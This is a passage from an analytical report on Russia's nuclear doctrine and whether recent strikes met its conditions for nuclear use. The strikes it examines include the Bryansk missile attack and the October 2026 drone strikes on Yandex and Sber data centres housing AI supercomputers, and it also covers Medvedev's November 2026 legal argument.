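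Under a literal reading of the document, the Bryansk strike met a condition for nuclear use on the day Putin signed it, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. PISM is probably right about what Russian planners had in mind, but if so, the written condition is much broader than the threshold Russia applied. The strike is the war's clearest evidence that paragraph 19 allows nuclear use without committing Russia to it.

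### The Oreshnik launch

Russia responded on 21 November by firing an experimental ballistic missile called Oreshnik at an aerospace factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear weapons but had conventional warheads this time. It releases several warheads that fly to their targets separately, a design that countries had previously reserved for nuclear missiles.

To a radar operator, such a launch looks like the beginning of a nuclear strike. Russia notified the United States in advance through the channels that the two countries maintain to reduce nuclear risks, which ensured that nobody mistook the launch for a nuclear one. The choice of missile still reminded Western governments of Russia's nuclear arsenal. Allison notes that the strike neither approached the nuclear threshold nor extended the fighting to new territory. Putin had talked in September of war with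 NATO, but he hit a city that Russia had been attacking for years.

Russian specialists were also considering non-nuclear responses. Buzhinsky, the retired general who doubted that the West would believe the new text, suggested giving anti-ship missiles to the Houthis, the Yemeni movement hostile to the United States. Putin had raised a similar idea in June, asking why Russia should not arm others to strike the countries that were arming Ukraine. Allison thinks Russia could hardly have spared the missiles, since it was already importing ballistic missiles from Iran.

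On 25 September 2024, Putin previewed changes to the nuclear doctrine and mentioned massed drones crossing the border. Five days later, journalists asked Peskov whether the Kremlin saw a drone attack on Russian regions as a provocation in light of the new policy. He called the document extremely important but said there was no need to appeal to it excessively or to look for "some linkages" each time, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru.

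Peskov's remarks in September and November are consistent if the Kremlin was more concerned with Western behaviour than with damage to Russia. He played down the doctrine when Ukraine used drones, and brought it up when Ukraine used missiles that Washington could still withhold. Putin used less nuclear language about Kursk, a far larger attack than Bryansk, than about the prospect of Western missiles. Two Russian experts cited by the Jamestown Foundation, Dmitry Suslov and Dmitri Trenin, say openly that the purpose of nuclear threats is to use fear of nuclear war to push Western politicians into negotiating, not to start one.

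### Were the thresholds a bluff?

Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between the invasion in February 2022 and mid-December 2024, a figure cited in a Carnegie Endowment article of January 2026. That is about one every eight days. According to the article, some commentators think that Russia was bluffing and that its threats stopped the West from helping Ukraine win, while others worry that too little caution could lead to nuclear war.

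The first group claims both that Russia would not have carried out its threats and that the threats changed what Western governments did. These claims can both be true, because a bluff works as long as the other side believes it.

The best evidence that Russia was bluffing is Putin's warning of September 2024. The president himself named a specific act, and when that act took place Russia did not treat NATO as a party to the war. The Kursk incursion is nearly as good evidence. Less than two weeks into the operation, Zelensky said that the "naïve, illusory concept of so-called red lines" had "crumbled", and asked his allies for long-range weapons. He had an interest in saying so, but he had a point. Ukraine did not tell NATO governments about the operation in advance, so their caution cannot explain why Russia never had to carry out a threat over it.

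Russia could have made its nuclear threats more believable by taking warheads out of storage and pairing them with missiles, but Allison finds that it has been cautious about such steps. When the hawkish Russian analyst Sergei Karaganov pressed Putin in June 2024 to climb the "ladder of nuclear escalation", Putin replied that no case for nuclear use had arisen.

According to PISM, Russian officials appeared to admit that earlier threats had failed to stop Western aid from growing, and gave this as one reason for revising the policy. Minic gives more weight to a long-term motive. He thinks a lower threshold would also compensate for Russia's weakened conventional forces and guard against a war with NATO, so it would make sense even if the threats over Ukraine had worked.

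Reports that Putin considered nuclear use during Ukraine's counteroffensives of late 2022 are evidence against the idea that Russia's nuclear threats were all theatre. William Burns, then director of the CIA, later spoke of a "genuine risk" that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons, according to *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (Desyatnikov, 2026). Putin has denied considering nuclear use.

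### Did the warnings hold back Western aid?

According to Lavikainen, a Finnish analyst, Russia's warnings were mainly meant to keep NATO from joining the war, but also to restrain military aid. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* divides the second aim into limiting the quantity, quality and use of Western weapons. Allison's history of the war's first three years shows how those limits changed.

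| Western step | Early position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 fighter jets | The United States held back | Change of heart in June 2023 |
| ATACMS missiles | Biden refused in 2022 and 2023 to send rockets that could strike into Russia | Longer-range version used against Crimea in early 2024, against Russia in November 2024 |
| Shorter-range American weapons fired into Russia | Forbidden | Allowed after Russia stepped up its attacks on Kharkiv region in 2024 |
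| British Storm Shadow missiles | Supplied in May 2023, but not for deep strikes into Russia | Used against Russia after the American decision of November 2024 |
| German Taurus missiles | Refused | Still refused throughout Olaf Scholz's time as chancellor |
| NATO combat troops in Ukraine | Ruled out | Raised by Macron in February 2024, rejected by the larger allies |

American officials told The Washington Post in 2023 that, in choosing weapons to send, they asked whether Ukraine needed them, whether it could use them, whether the United States had them, and "What is the Russian response going to be?" This is the most direct evidence that Russian warnings mattered, because it comes from the people making the decisions. Secretary of State Antony Blinken reportedly told experts that a Ukrainian operation to retake Crimea would be a red line for Russia, and this made Washington reluctant to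 send ATACMS.

But three of the four questions have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Shortages and training would have slowed some deliveries even if Putin had never mentioned his arsenal, but they cannot explain the rules on use. Once Ukraine has a missile, firing it at Bryansk takes no more supplies or training than firing it at Crimea, so a ban on firing it into Russia can hardly be about anything except Russia's reaction. Allison concludes that Russian intimidation had some success in constraining aid, and that American policy was overcautious from early 2023 at the latest.

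Schneider, in *How Russian Coercion Diminished Deterrence*, goes further and argues that the United States showed the world that it could be deterred. He cites Biden's announcement in December 2021 that he would answer an invasion only with economic sanctions. This came before the wartime threats, so it is better evidence for the effect of Russia's nuclear arsenal than of its warnings. Biden would probably have kept American troops out of a war with a nuclear power whatever Putin said.

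The effect on aid also wore off. Most of the limits in the table were gone by May 2025, when Western governments disclosed that they had agreed to lift all remaining range restrictions on their missiles. IAI reads the 2024 text as an attempt to revive pressure that was weakening. Desyatnikov thinks the threats constrained the Biden administration but had backfired by October 2025, when they failed to intimidate President Donald Trump.

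### Why non-use does not settle it

The fact that Russia did not use nuclear weapons is consistent with both accounts, much as it was with several after the strikes on the radars and bombers. Russia would have held back if it was bluffing, but also if it was serious and Western governments stayed below the point at which it would act. Critics call the limits needless, but a defender of Biden would credit them with preventing escalation.

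Putin also faced other restraints. In September 2022, American officials threatened "catastrophic" consequences if Russia used nuclear weapons. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said in 2024 that Washington had told Moscow it would destroy Russia's positions in Ukraine with conventional weapons if Russia set off a nuclear device. China and India also opposed nuclear use. Any of these could have held Putin back even if his threats were sincere.

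Western governments also moved in small steps. According to the officials who spoke to The Washington Post, these governments checked that Russia had not escalated after each step before considering the next. Sergei Markov, a Russian analyst, described the method as cutting Russia's red lines into "dozens of small thin red threads". Russia tolerated each step, but that does not show what it would have done if all of them had come at once in 2022, when its army was retreating.

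Allison writes that without records of how the decisions were made, nobody can establish why more serious escalation did not occur. Western archives may one day show how much American officials feared a nuclear response, but only Russian archives could show whether that fear was justified.

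## The October 2026 strikes on Yandex and Sber data centres

Between 8 and 14 October 2026, drones hit three Yandex data centres and a fourth that Sber was still building. These were the first confirmed major drone attacks on Russian data centres. Two of the sites housed large AI supercomputers, so Russia's response is the first real evidence of how it treats an attack on its AI compute, the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. By then Russia had been bombing Ukrainian data centres for about a month.

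### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres

A Russian missile destroyed the Ukrainian government's backup data centre in Kyiv in February 2022, and another attack damaged a commercial data centre there in July 2026, according to RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»* (2026). Systematic strikes began in mid-September 2026 with an attack on the Kyiv site of BeMobile, a large commercial operator. On 23 September Russian strikes cut or disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households in and around the city. The next day Russia hit Parkovy, which RTVI describes as the country's largest data centre. It then struck the telecoms company Cosmonova's site twice in two days, and the company closed it. Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations* reports that two television channels, one of them run for the military, suspended broadcasting.

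Russia gave military reasons for its strikes on Ukrainian data centres. According to the Russian technology news site CNews, the defence ministry claimed that one centre processed intelligence for the Ukrainian army, that another supported the Starlink satellite network, and that Parkovy supplied the army with computing power. RTVI adds that Ukrainian data centres work with Maven, an American system that processes battlefield information and helps to choose targets. The Institute for the Study of War saw a broader purpose, and thought the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" because its army was suffering setbacks, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026).

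The campaign weakens any later Russian claim that an attack on a commercial data centre is intolerable in itself. Russia's defence ministry had argued that such a building becomes a target once an army uses its computers.

### Four sites in a week

| Date | Site | AI supercomputers there | What the owner confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo (Ryazan region) | Two | Fire, serious damage, complete shutdown |
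| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | None named | Several modules completely out of action |
| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | One | Damaged infrastructure, complete shutdown |
| 14 October | Sber, Balakovo (Saratov region) | One planned for 2027 | An attack, with all services working normally |

Power at Sasovo began to fail at about 1:30 a.m. Yandex initially said its main consumer services were still running, but many other companies rent its computers. The websites of Russian Railways and several state news agencies stopped working, and a monitoring service counted 58,268 complaints in a day. The Kaluga site, which opened in 2023, has more electrical capacity than Sasovo. It can draw 63 megawatts and holds more than 3,800 server racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* (2026).

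The loss of the Vladimir data centre two days later did the most visible harm, because Yandex had less spare capacity left. Users lost access to payments, taxis and food delivery. Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026) reports that Yandex told cloud customers its remaining resources were "unstable" and that they should activate their own disaster plans.

The raid on Balakovo killed a woman and damaged homes. The Russian newspaper Kommersant called it the city's heaviest drone attack of the war. Sber plans to have about 120,000 servers at its data centre there, with a peak demand of 82 megawatts, and some blocks were already in use. Photographs in The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* suggest damage to the data centre and to a hangar about 200 metres away. Sber did not describe the damage.

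In mid-November the Ukrainian news site LB.ua claimed that Ukraine had hit six of the 12 large data centres run by Yandex, Sber and the Russian social media company VK, but the owners' confirmations it lists cover only the four regions in the table. LB.ua also reported disruption to VK's services in the Leningrad region, which could have come from a strike there or from the effects of strikes elsewhere. It reported problems with Sber's AI model GigaChat too, which contradicts the bank's assurance that everything worked.

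### Who attacked, and what they were aiming at

Ukraine came close to admitting responsibility but did not do so formally. Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* reports that after the Sasovo strike Zelensky said, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion," and added that he could not share all the details. After the Balakovo strike, the Ukrainian drone and missile maker Fire Point publicly claimed responsibility and joked that Sber was next in a relay race.

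The target at Sasovo was unclear at first. Yandex's servers occupy former premises of Sasta, a machine-tool plant that supplies defence manufacturers and has been under British sanctions since 2024. The Kyiv Independent could not establish whether the drones were aimed at the data centre, the plant or both (*Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*). The regional governor mentioned only a burning roof at "one of the enterprises".

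Yandex's data centre was very probably the target at Sasovo, although the attackers may have been glad to damage the plant as well. Drones hit three of Yandex's five major data centres in four days, and the three sites have little in common except their owner. If Sasovo had been the only strike, the plant would have been the likelier target, because Ukraine often attacks defence suppliers and had never been known to attack a Russian data centre.

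It is less clear whether Ukraine wanted to destroy AI compute. Reuters thought the strikes seemed aimed at Russia's attempt to compete with the United States and China in AI, according to Newsbeast's *Ουκρανικά drones χτύπησαν το μεγαλύτερο data center της Ρωσίας* (2026). People closer to the decision talked about retaliation. A senior official familiar with the operation told Politico that the Ukrainians wanted to show that "both sides can play in this game", according to Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*. The choice of sites fits both motives, because Yandex and Sber lead Russia's AI market and also run services whose failure millions of Russians would notice.

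### The machines at Sasovo and Vladimir

The drones hit the sites of all three Yandex supercomputers in the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of machines by how fast they solve a standard set of equations.

| Machine | Site | In service since | Speed in petaflops | Rank, November 2021 | Rank, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Sasovo | June 2021 | 21.53 | 19 | 101 |
| Galushkin | Vladimir | June 2021 | 16.02 | 36 | 134 |
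| Lyapunov | Sasovo | December 2020 | 12.81 | 40 | 161 |

Together the machines reach 50.36 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), and Sasovo had about two thirds of that. They work independently, so losing one site would not have stopped the machine at the other. Yandex built them around the A100, a chip the American company Nvidia released in 2020, and uses them to train its YandexGPT model. In 2021 the Russian computer scientist Sergei Abramov told the newspaper Vedomosti that Chervonenkis alone might have cost $7 million to $10 million.

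These machines were big by Russian standards but old and fairly small by international ones, as their fall in the ranking shows, and sanctions have made them hard to replace. All three of Yandex's ranked above Sber's best-known supercomputer, Christofari Neo, which also uses A100 chips and was 167th in June 2026. No drone hit Christofari Neo, which is in Moscow. Sber estimates that Russian AI developers are six to nine months behind their American and Chinese rivals and blames the shortage of chips, according to NDTV's *Drone Strike Hits Major Data Centre Owned By Leading Russian AI Company*.

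The named machines were probably not the only AI compute at these sites. In a September 2026 Forbes interview quoted by CNews, Yandex executive Valery Stromov said the company trains models at night on servers that answer users' requests by day. Damage to an ordinary-looking server hall may therefore also reduce Yandex's training capacity, though nobody outside the company knows by how much.

### Confirmed damage and unconfirmed claims

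Yandex said nothing about its supercomputers for more than two weeks, and the reports published in the meantime were pessimistic. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* judged that the machines were unlikely to have survived so large a fire. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) summarises a more detailed account by the science publication T-invariant. According to T-invariant, the data centres' cooling systems, which use outside air, drew soot into the server racks and caused short circuits. It estimated that cleaning could take up to half a year and replacing ruined chips much longer, which would set Russian AI back by years.

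On 26 October Yandex announced that none of the three machines had been damaged. It had already taken them out of the buildings that were hit and was setting them up elsewhere, although it gave no date for switching them on. The Russian site ServerNews and several newspapers carried the statement, but none of them cited an outside inspection. Yandex has an obvious interest in reassuring customers and shareholders. Still, a false claim would be risky, because the company would soon have to show that it could still train models.

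In both accounts, the machines stopped. Even by Yandex's account, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were out of use for at least 18 days. The claim that Russia lost years of AI development depends on whether the chips burned or shorted, which is unconfirmed.

On 8 October Yandex said it could not confirm whether the equipment at Sasovo was recoverable, and the next day it described the site as seriously damaged. Vedomosti reported that Yandex restored the main functions of its advertising service on 20 October and that, by the company's own count, it had recovered access to 90.47 percent of its cloud customers' data by 23 October. A new site opened that day. CNews reported that restoring the damaged centres, including buying and configuring new equipment, could take up to half a year if there were no more attacks.

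### What the Kremlin and the ministries did

Peskov first treated the strikes as a company's problem. On 13 October he said that the government was discussing Yandex's difficulties, that it was too early to talk about financial losses, and that "the company is strong and powerful", according to CNA's *Kremlin says the government is discussing Yandex's problems after Ukrainian strikes*. The next day, after Balakovo, he told reporters that companies were working to protect their buildings, which he admitted was difficult and expensive. He also said that the country's leaders were thinking about the problem and that nobody should forget the president's decree, a reference to an August 2026 decree on critical infrastructure, Interfax reported.

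Also on 14 October, Putin held an unannounced meeting on "information security" with senior officials and Herman Gref, the head of Sber. The Kremlin denied that the meeting was connected with the strikes.

Putin spoke publicly about the strikes on 15 October, at a video meeting with the business association Delovaya Rossiya. The founder of Wildberries, an online retailer whose warehouses Ukraine had been burning since July, brought up those attacks. Putin replied that Ukraine kept doing things that Russia should probably have foreseen. "They started it," he said, adding that Russia was now answering and that the other side was already squealing about its energy and data centres. The Bulgarian newspaper Sega observed that he mentioned the data centres almost in passing. He had the order of events wrong. Kurir's *PUTIN NAJAVIO OSVETU UKRAJINI*, which draws on The Moscow Times, points out that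 his own defence ministry had announced strikes on Ukrainian data centres in September.

Maksut Shadaev, the minister for digital development, told a parliamentary committee that his ministry and the defence ministry were discussing how to protect data centres. He praised Yandex for keeping its services running under an attack of that size, and his ministry helped the company find extra sites. Investigators opened a terrorism case over Balakovo, as the Investigative Committee had opened a criminal case after Operation Spiderweb. Businesses were also talking to the government about building data centres in countries Moscow regards as friendly.

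Russia also kept hitting Ukrainian data centres. On 22 November the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty reported that drones had struck the server rooms of MKM Telecom. On 2 December, according to CNews, Russia hit a data centre in Dnipro that it said processed intelligence and satellite images. A day later the Russian defence ministry's television channel, Zvezda, announced another strike, at Vyshhorod near Kyiv. All three strikes were conventional. Russia had been making such attacks since before the Sasovo fire, so it is hard to tell how much of this was retaliation.

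In their reported remarks in October, neither Putin, Peskov nor Shadaev mentioned nuclear weapons or the Basic Principles in connection with the strikes. Medvedev's article followed in November. The three men's silence is more informative because the Russian government often discusses nuclear weapons. Peskov had brought up the new nuclear policy on the day of the Bryansk missile strike, but after the October drone strikes disabled services across the country, he talked about losses, compensation and the cost of protection.

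The comment closest to the language of the nuclear policy came from outside the government. Andrei Shevchenko, a digital security specialist, told the news agency Rosbalt that the strikes were an attempt to harm Russia's "digital sovereignty", not only one company's equipment. CNews opened its report on the ministries' plans with this view, but no official quoted in the report repeated it.

### The August 2026 decree

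Peskov's reminder was about Decree No. 604, which Putin signed on 24 August 2026, when Ukrainian drones were burning warehouses and refineries almost every night. The decree lets the government take temporary control of a company's property, shares and rights if the company fails to protect a critical site. According to the Russian edition of The Insider, the grounds include late or missing security measures, ineffective defence against drones, and slow repairs after an attack. The government decides on Putin's instruction. The federal property agency then runs the assets by default, with all of an owner's powers except the right to sell. There is no time limit.

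Peskov explained the decree by saying that owners often neglected to defend their businesses against drones. First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov promised that the state would not use it on a large scale. Kommersant found that lawyers and companies were less sure, because the triggers are vague and the decree does not settle where an owner's duty to defend a site ends and the defence ministry's begins. The October strikes gave both Yandex and Sber reason to worry about this. The military blogger Aleksandr Kots nevertheless held up Sber as a model of how a business can protect itself (Teodoreanu, 2026, *Atacuri cu drone în Rusia*), but he was being generous, since Sber's site was unfinished and ran few services.

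The decree's list of critical infrastructure covers fuel and energy, industry, communications, utilities, transport and logistics. It also includes any other site the authorities consider especially important to security, the economy or the life of the population. A large data centre fits under communications or the open-ended category, and Peskov evidently thought the decree applied to data centres.

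### Why "critical" means different things

Russia has a separate law on critical information infrastructure, Federal Law No. 187-FZ of 2017. It covers information systems, communication networks and automated control systems whose owners work in listed fields such as banking, communications, energy, transport, health care and defence. It does not classify data centre buildings themselves. Each owner assesses the harm that a system's failure would do to people, the economy, the environment, political life, and defence and security, then assigns the system to one of three categories of significance or to none. Systems in a category go on a government register, and their owners must meet security rules that mainly concern hacking.

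Whether this law covers a data centre depends on the systems that run in it. Sber's payment systems are banking systems, so the law almost certainly covers them, but it might not cover a taxi app. The same server hall could hold both, so some systems in a data centre may count as critical information infrastructure while others do not.

The closest match to the wording of the critical-sites clause is in Russia's 1994 law on emergencies. It defines a "critically important site" (*kriticheski vazhnyy obyekt*) as one whose failure would make the authorities lose control of the economy of the country or a region, or seriously reduce the population's safety. The August decree lists such sites, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. Paragraph 19(c) of the Basic Principles uses the same Russian phrase, with the words "state or military" in the middle.

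A Russian lawyer could therefore call the biggest data centres "critically important sites" with some justification, and the term would be closer to the nuclear policy's wording than the English word "infrastructure" suggests. But the emergencies law classifies sites by how their failure would affect the economy and the public, while 19(c) also requires that the failure disrupt the nuclear response. A data centre can easily meet the emergencies law's criteria without having anything to do with the nuclear response.

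Under the August decree, the owner of a critical site takes on duties and risks losing control of the business. Under the 2017 law, the site is subject to security rules and listed on a register. Neither designation gives a site special standing in nuclear policy, but the decree might matter indirectly. If the government used it to take over a private data centre, the building would more clearly count as a "state" site, one of the criteria in 19(c) that a company like Yandex otherwise has trouble meeting.

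### Whether data centres are lawful targets

Under the laws of war, a civilian building such as a data centre becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the laws of war, told Politico that a data centre might qualify if it stored military intelligence or ran AI tools for the armed forces. Hosting propaganda accounts or bot networks would not be enough, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*. This matters because some Ukrainians defended the strikes by pointing to a drop in pro-Russian bots on social media, though independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes had directly disrupted Russian disinformation.

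Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute thought the attacks "likely violate international humanitarian law". Ukraine's defenders would answer that Russian data centres help to coordinate military supplies and process intelligence. LB.ua makes this claim but gives no evidence for any of the four sites. If it were true of Sasovo or Vladimir, Mačák's test might be met, but an attacker would still have to weigh the military gain against the harm to civilians who lose payments and communications. Politico compared data centres to power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians, and EuroZprávy.cz's *Je to ještě legitimní cíl?* notes that lawyers have argued over such targets before. Drones had also hit three Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the American and Israeli conflict with Iran earlier in 2026.

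The same test applies to Russia's strikes in Kyiv, where Russia claimed a military use for most of its targets. Whether a strike was lawful does not affect whether Russia could publicly justify a nuclear response, because the conditions in paragraph 19 do not depend on legality. A lawful strike on a command bunker could meet 19(c), while an illegal strike on a data centre could meet none of the conditions.

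### The conditions of paragraph 19

Conditions (a) and (b) are easy to exclude. Every report of the four strikes describes drones, not ballistic missiles or weapons of mass destruction.

Read literally, the air-attack clause, 19(e), comes closest to covering the strikes. It applies to drones whatever they hit, provided that the launch is "massive" and the drones cross the border. Reports of the Sasovo attack give little support for calling it "massive", as the governor counted only two drones shot down over his region. But CNews described the Balakovo raid as *massirovannaya*, the adjective used in 19(e), and drones from Ukraine would have had to cross the border to reach Balakovo.

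Even so, this reading would make the clause absurd. Ukrainian drones successfully attacked Russian refineries at least 194 times in the first half of 2026, according to a Financial Times count cited by The Insider. Russia itself sent 150 drones at Ukraine in a single August night, which the Bulgarian broadcaster Darik News reported as routine. If an attack the size of the Balakovo raid were enough, Russia would have had published grounds for nuclear war for much of the year. Whatever the drafters meant by "massive", Russian leaders have not applied the term to the raids that Russia now regularly faces.

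One of Russia's largest nuclear power plants is also near Balakovo and accounts for 78 percent of Saratov region's electricity. No official said the drones had targeted or reached it. If a drone had damaged a reactor, that would have mattered far more than the damage to the data centre, and Moscow might have had an argument under the conventional-aggression clause.

The strikes did not meet the second half of clause 19(c), the critical-sites clause, which requires that disabling a site would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. No known part of the warning and launch system runs through Sber or Yandex, and nothing in the official response suggested that anyone in Moscow was worried about that system. The first half is easier to meet. The drones acted on the sites, and the largest Russian data centres might well count as critically important. Sber's site is also arguably a "state"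 one, because the Russian state owns just over half of the bank and officials planned to move part of GosTech, the government's digital platform, to Balakovo. The case for Yandex is weaker because it is a private company.

Russia did not use nuclear weapons even after severe damage to the Armavir warning radar. A strike on a commercial data centre would be a stronger case for nuclear use only if the centre were much more closely connected to the nuclear forces than anyone has shown. A secret connection cannot be ruled out, and the Kremlin would be unlikely to disclose one.

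The strikes took no territory, so the conventional-aggression clause, 19(d), could apply only if they threatened Russia's sovereignty. On the broad Russian usage of that term that Grajewski describes, Shevchenko's phrase about digital sovereignty reasonably describes what was at stake. The clause also requires the threat to be critical. Peskov called the company strong, Shadaev pointed out that its services were still working, and Putin treated the strikes as one more irritation in a long war. Officials have reasons to play down damage, but a government that wanted to claim a critical threat would first have to stop doing so. The joint-attack provision would not help show that the threat was critical, since it only widens responsibility for an attack.

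The Kremlin's response is good evidence that it did not regard these four strikes, by these attackers, as a nuclear matter. It is much weaker evidence of how the Kremlin would regard a strike that deprived Russia of its AI compute. Yandex said its supercomputers were undamaged, and Sber's planned supercomputer was not due until 2027. Russia's AI companies lost some weeks of work and a lot of money but could still train their models.

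The attacker's identity also limits what the strikes show about Russia's nuclear thresholds. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia was already at war with it and had hit its data centres first. Putin therefore had an easy conventional response, which he was already using. He would not have had the same response ready if a nuclear power had launched the drones.

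## Medvedev's November 2026 article and other official readings

On 23 November 2026, almost six weeks after drones attacked Sber's data centre at Balakovo, Dmitri Medvedev published an article on nuclear weapons in the Moscow Journal of International Law. Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of the Security Council, claimed that Russia's opponents had already given it formal grounds to consider a nuclear strike. If he reads the Basic Principles correctly, they cover many more attacks on Russian infrastructure than their wording suggests.

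### What Medvedev claimed

Most of the article, "State Sovereignty and Nuclear Weapons", is about the theory of sovereignty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the American and Israeli attack on Iran. The paragraphs that made headlines concern Ukraine. TASS quoted them as part of the journal article, but Vedomosti appears to have taken them from a longer version on Medvedev's website, where the passage on pre-emptive strikes is in a footnote.

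The extracts in Kommersant and an English digest from TASS contain five claims about nuclear use:

- A massive non-nuclear air attack that could cause man-made, environmental or social catastrophes raises the question of a pre-emptive nuclear strike.
- If the West gave Ukraine nuclear weapons, openly or secretly, Russia might have to act first.
- Ukraine, NATO countries and some other Western states have "formally" created situations in which Russia allows for a nuclear strike.
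- The war has not yet made nuclear use directly necessary.
- When the policy's scenarios occur, the president is "not only entitled but also obligated" to use nuclear weapons.

None of the published extracts mentions data centres, and the passages on Ukraine do not name any particular strike. Ukraine had just disabled services that millions of Russians use, and Medvedev could easily have applied the phrase "social catastrophes" to that disruption, but he does not do so in the extracts.

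### A risk turned into a condition

Medvedev's claim about catastrophes combines two provisions that are separate in the decree. His reference to a massive air attack resembles the air-attack clause, 19(e), which sets a condition for nuclear use. His reference to catastrophes comes from paragraph 15(h), which only lists a risk. In the wording TASS published, an adversary who creates such a threat brings a pre-emptive strike "into practical consideration".

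| | Paragraph 15(h) | Paragraph 19(e) | Medvedev's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role in the policy | Military risk | Condition for possible nuclear use | Ground for a pre-emptive strike |
| Weapons | Any | Aircraft, missiles, drones and similar | Non-nuclear air and space weapons |
| Scale | Not specified | Massive launch | Massive use |
| Must cross Russia's border | No | Yes | No |
| Target | Environmentally hazardous facilities | Any | Any |
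| Consequences | Possible disaster | None required | Possible catastrophe |

Unlike 19(e), Medvedev's version requires a raid to threaten a catastrophe. It does not require the attack to cross Russia's border, so it could cover drones that saboteurs launch from inside Russia, as Ukraine did in Operation Spiderweb. Unlike 15(h), it covers only massive non-nuclear air attacks, but the target need not be an environmentally hazardous facility. It could therefore apply to a drone raid on data centres that stopped payments and emergency calls across several regions, provided Moscow called the result a social catastrophe. Under the decree, the same raid could not meet 15(h), and meeting 15(h) would not be enough to permit nuclear use anyway.

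Medvedev also writes of "military threats", whereas paragraph 15 lists dangers that may grow into threats. In Russian military documents, a threat is more serious than a danger.

Medvedev is also imprecise about the kind of strike he means. The Russian word *uprezhdayushchiy* (pre-emptive) normally describes a strike against an attack that is about to happen, and *preventivnyy* (preventive) a strike against a danger that may develop later. Medvedev uses both, and TASS translates both as "preemptive". He concedes that the policy does not directly provide for preventive use, but a few lines later writes that it in effect permits a preventive strike if the state's existence is under threat or Russia has suffered "unacceptable damage". In the second case, the strike would be retaliation. The existence test comes from the 2020 text, and the Basic Principles use the phrase "unacceptable damage"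 for what Russia's forces must be able to inflict on an adversary.

Giving Ukraine nuclear weapons is not a condition for nuclear use in paragraph 19 either. Deploying nuclear weapons in non-nuclear states is another of the risks in paragraph 15. But under 19(b), Russia would have a published ground for nuclear use if someone used such a weapon against it.

The claim that opponents have "formally" created the situations described in the policy is much stronger. Medvedev does not say which situations he means, but on a literal reading the ATACMS strike on Bryansk met 19(a), and some of the larger drone raids arguably met 19(e). However, he also blames Western states outside NATO, and neither the joint-attack provision nor paragraph 10, on coalitions, covers a non-nuclear country outside the alliance that merely supplies Ukraine.

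### A right turned into a duty

In the Basic Principles, Russia only "reserves the right" to use nuclear weapons and leaves the decision to the president, so he has no duty to use them whenever a condition is met. The regional news agency Tatar-inform went even further than Medvedev and reported that Russia's leaders would be "legally" obliged to act.

Article 80 of the Russian constitution, which a defender of Medvedev could cite, makes the president responsible for protecting the country's sovereignty and territorial integrity. It does not prescribe the means, so a president who answered an attack with conventional missiles would comply with it.

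Medvedev's argument also undermines the idea that the president has a duty to use nuclear weapons. If Russia's opponents have already created the situations described in the policy, and the president must use nuclear weapons when those situations arise, then Putin has been failing in his duty since he signed the decree. Medvedev avoids this conclusion by adding that the commander-in-chief always considers all the factors and whether the response is proportionate to the harm, which makes using nuclear weapons a choice.

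He may have had a practical reason for writing "obligated" anyway. A Russian threat of nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be so dangerous for Russia itself, but it becomes slightly more credible if the president has no choice. Medvedev admits in the same passage that the doctrine largely serves to signal to an adversary the consequences of crossing a "red line".

### What the International Court of Justice held in 1996

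Medvedev bases his legal argument on an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations. The General Assembly asked the Court in December 1994 whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstances. The Court gave its opinion, which does not bind states, in July 1996.

The judges found unanimously that international law does not specifically authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and by eleven votes to three that it contains no comprehensive ban on them as such. They were also unanimous that any use would have to comply with the UN Charter's limits on force and with the laws of war.

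The judges split seven to seven on the hardest question, and the Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, broke the tie with his casting vote. The Court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons "would generally be contrary" to the laws of war, but could not conclude definitively whether it would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when "the very survival of a State would be at stake".

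Medvedev quotes the opinion's passage on state survival. The extracts in Kommersant and the separate TASS report on his legal argument do not include the finding that nuclear use would generally be unlawful. He also gives the opinion the wrong title. "Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons in Armed Conflict" is the title of a separate request from the World Health Organization, which the Court declined to answer on the day it issued this opinion.

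Medvedev concludes from the question the Court left unanswered that international law does not prohibit a state from using nuclear weapons to save itself, and that such use would not be a crime or even a violation. He considers the Court's uncertainty unimportant because, he says, international law contains no direct ban.

The gap cannot support that conclusion. The Court did not find nuclear use lawful when it said it could not decide whether it was lawful or unlawful, and someone who thinks all nuclear use is illegal could cite the same sentence just as well. Bedjaoui wrote in a separate declaration that the Court's inability to go further should not be read as leaving the door ajar to legality. Three of the judges who voted against the finding did so because they thought nuclear use was unlawful in every circumstance.

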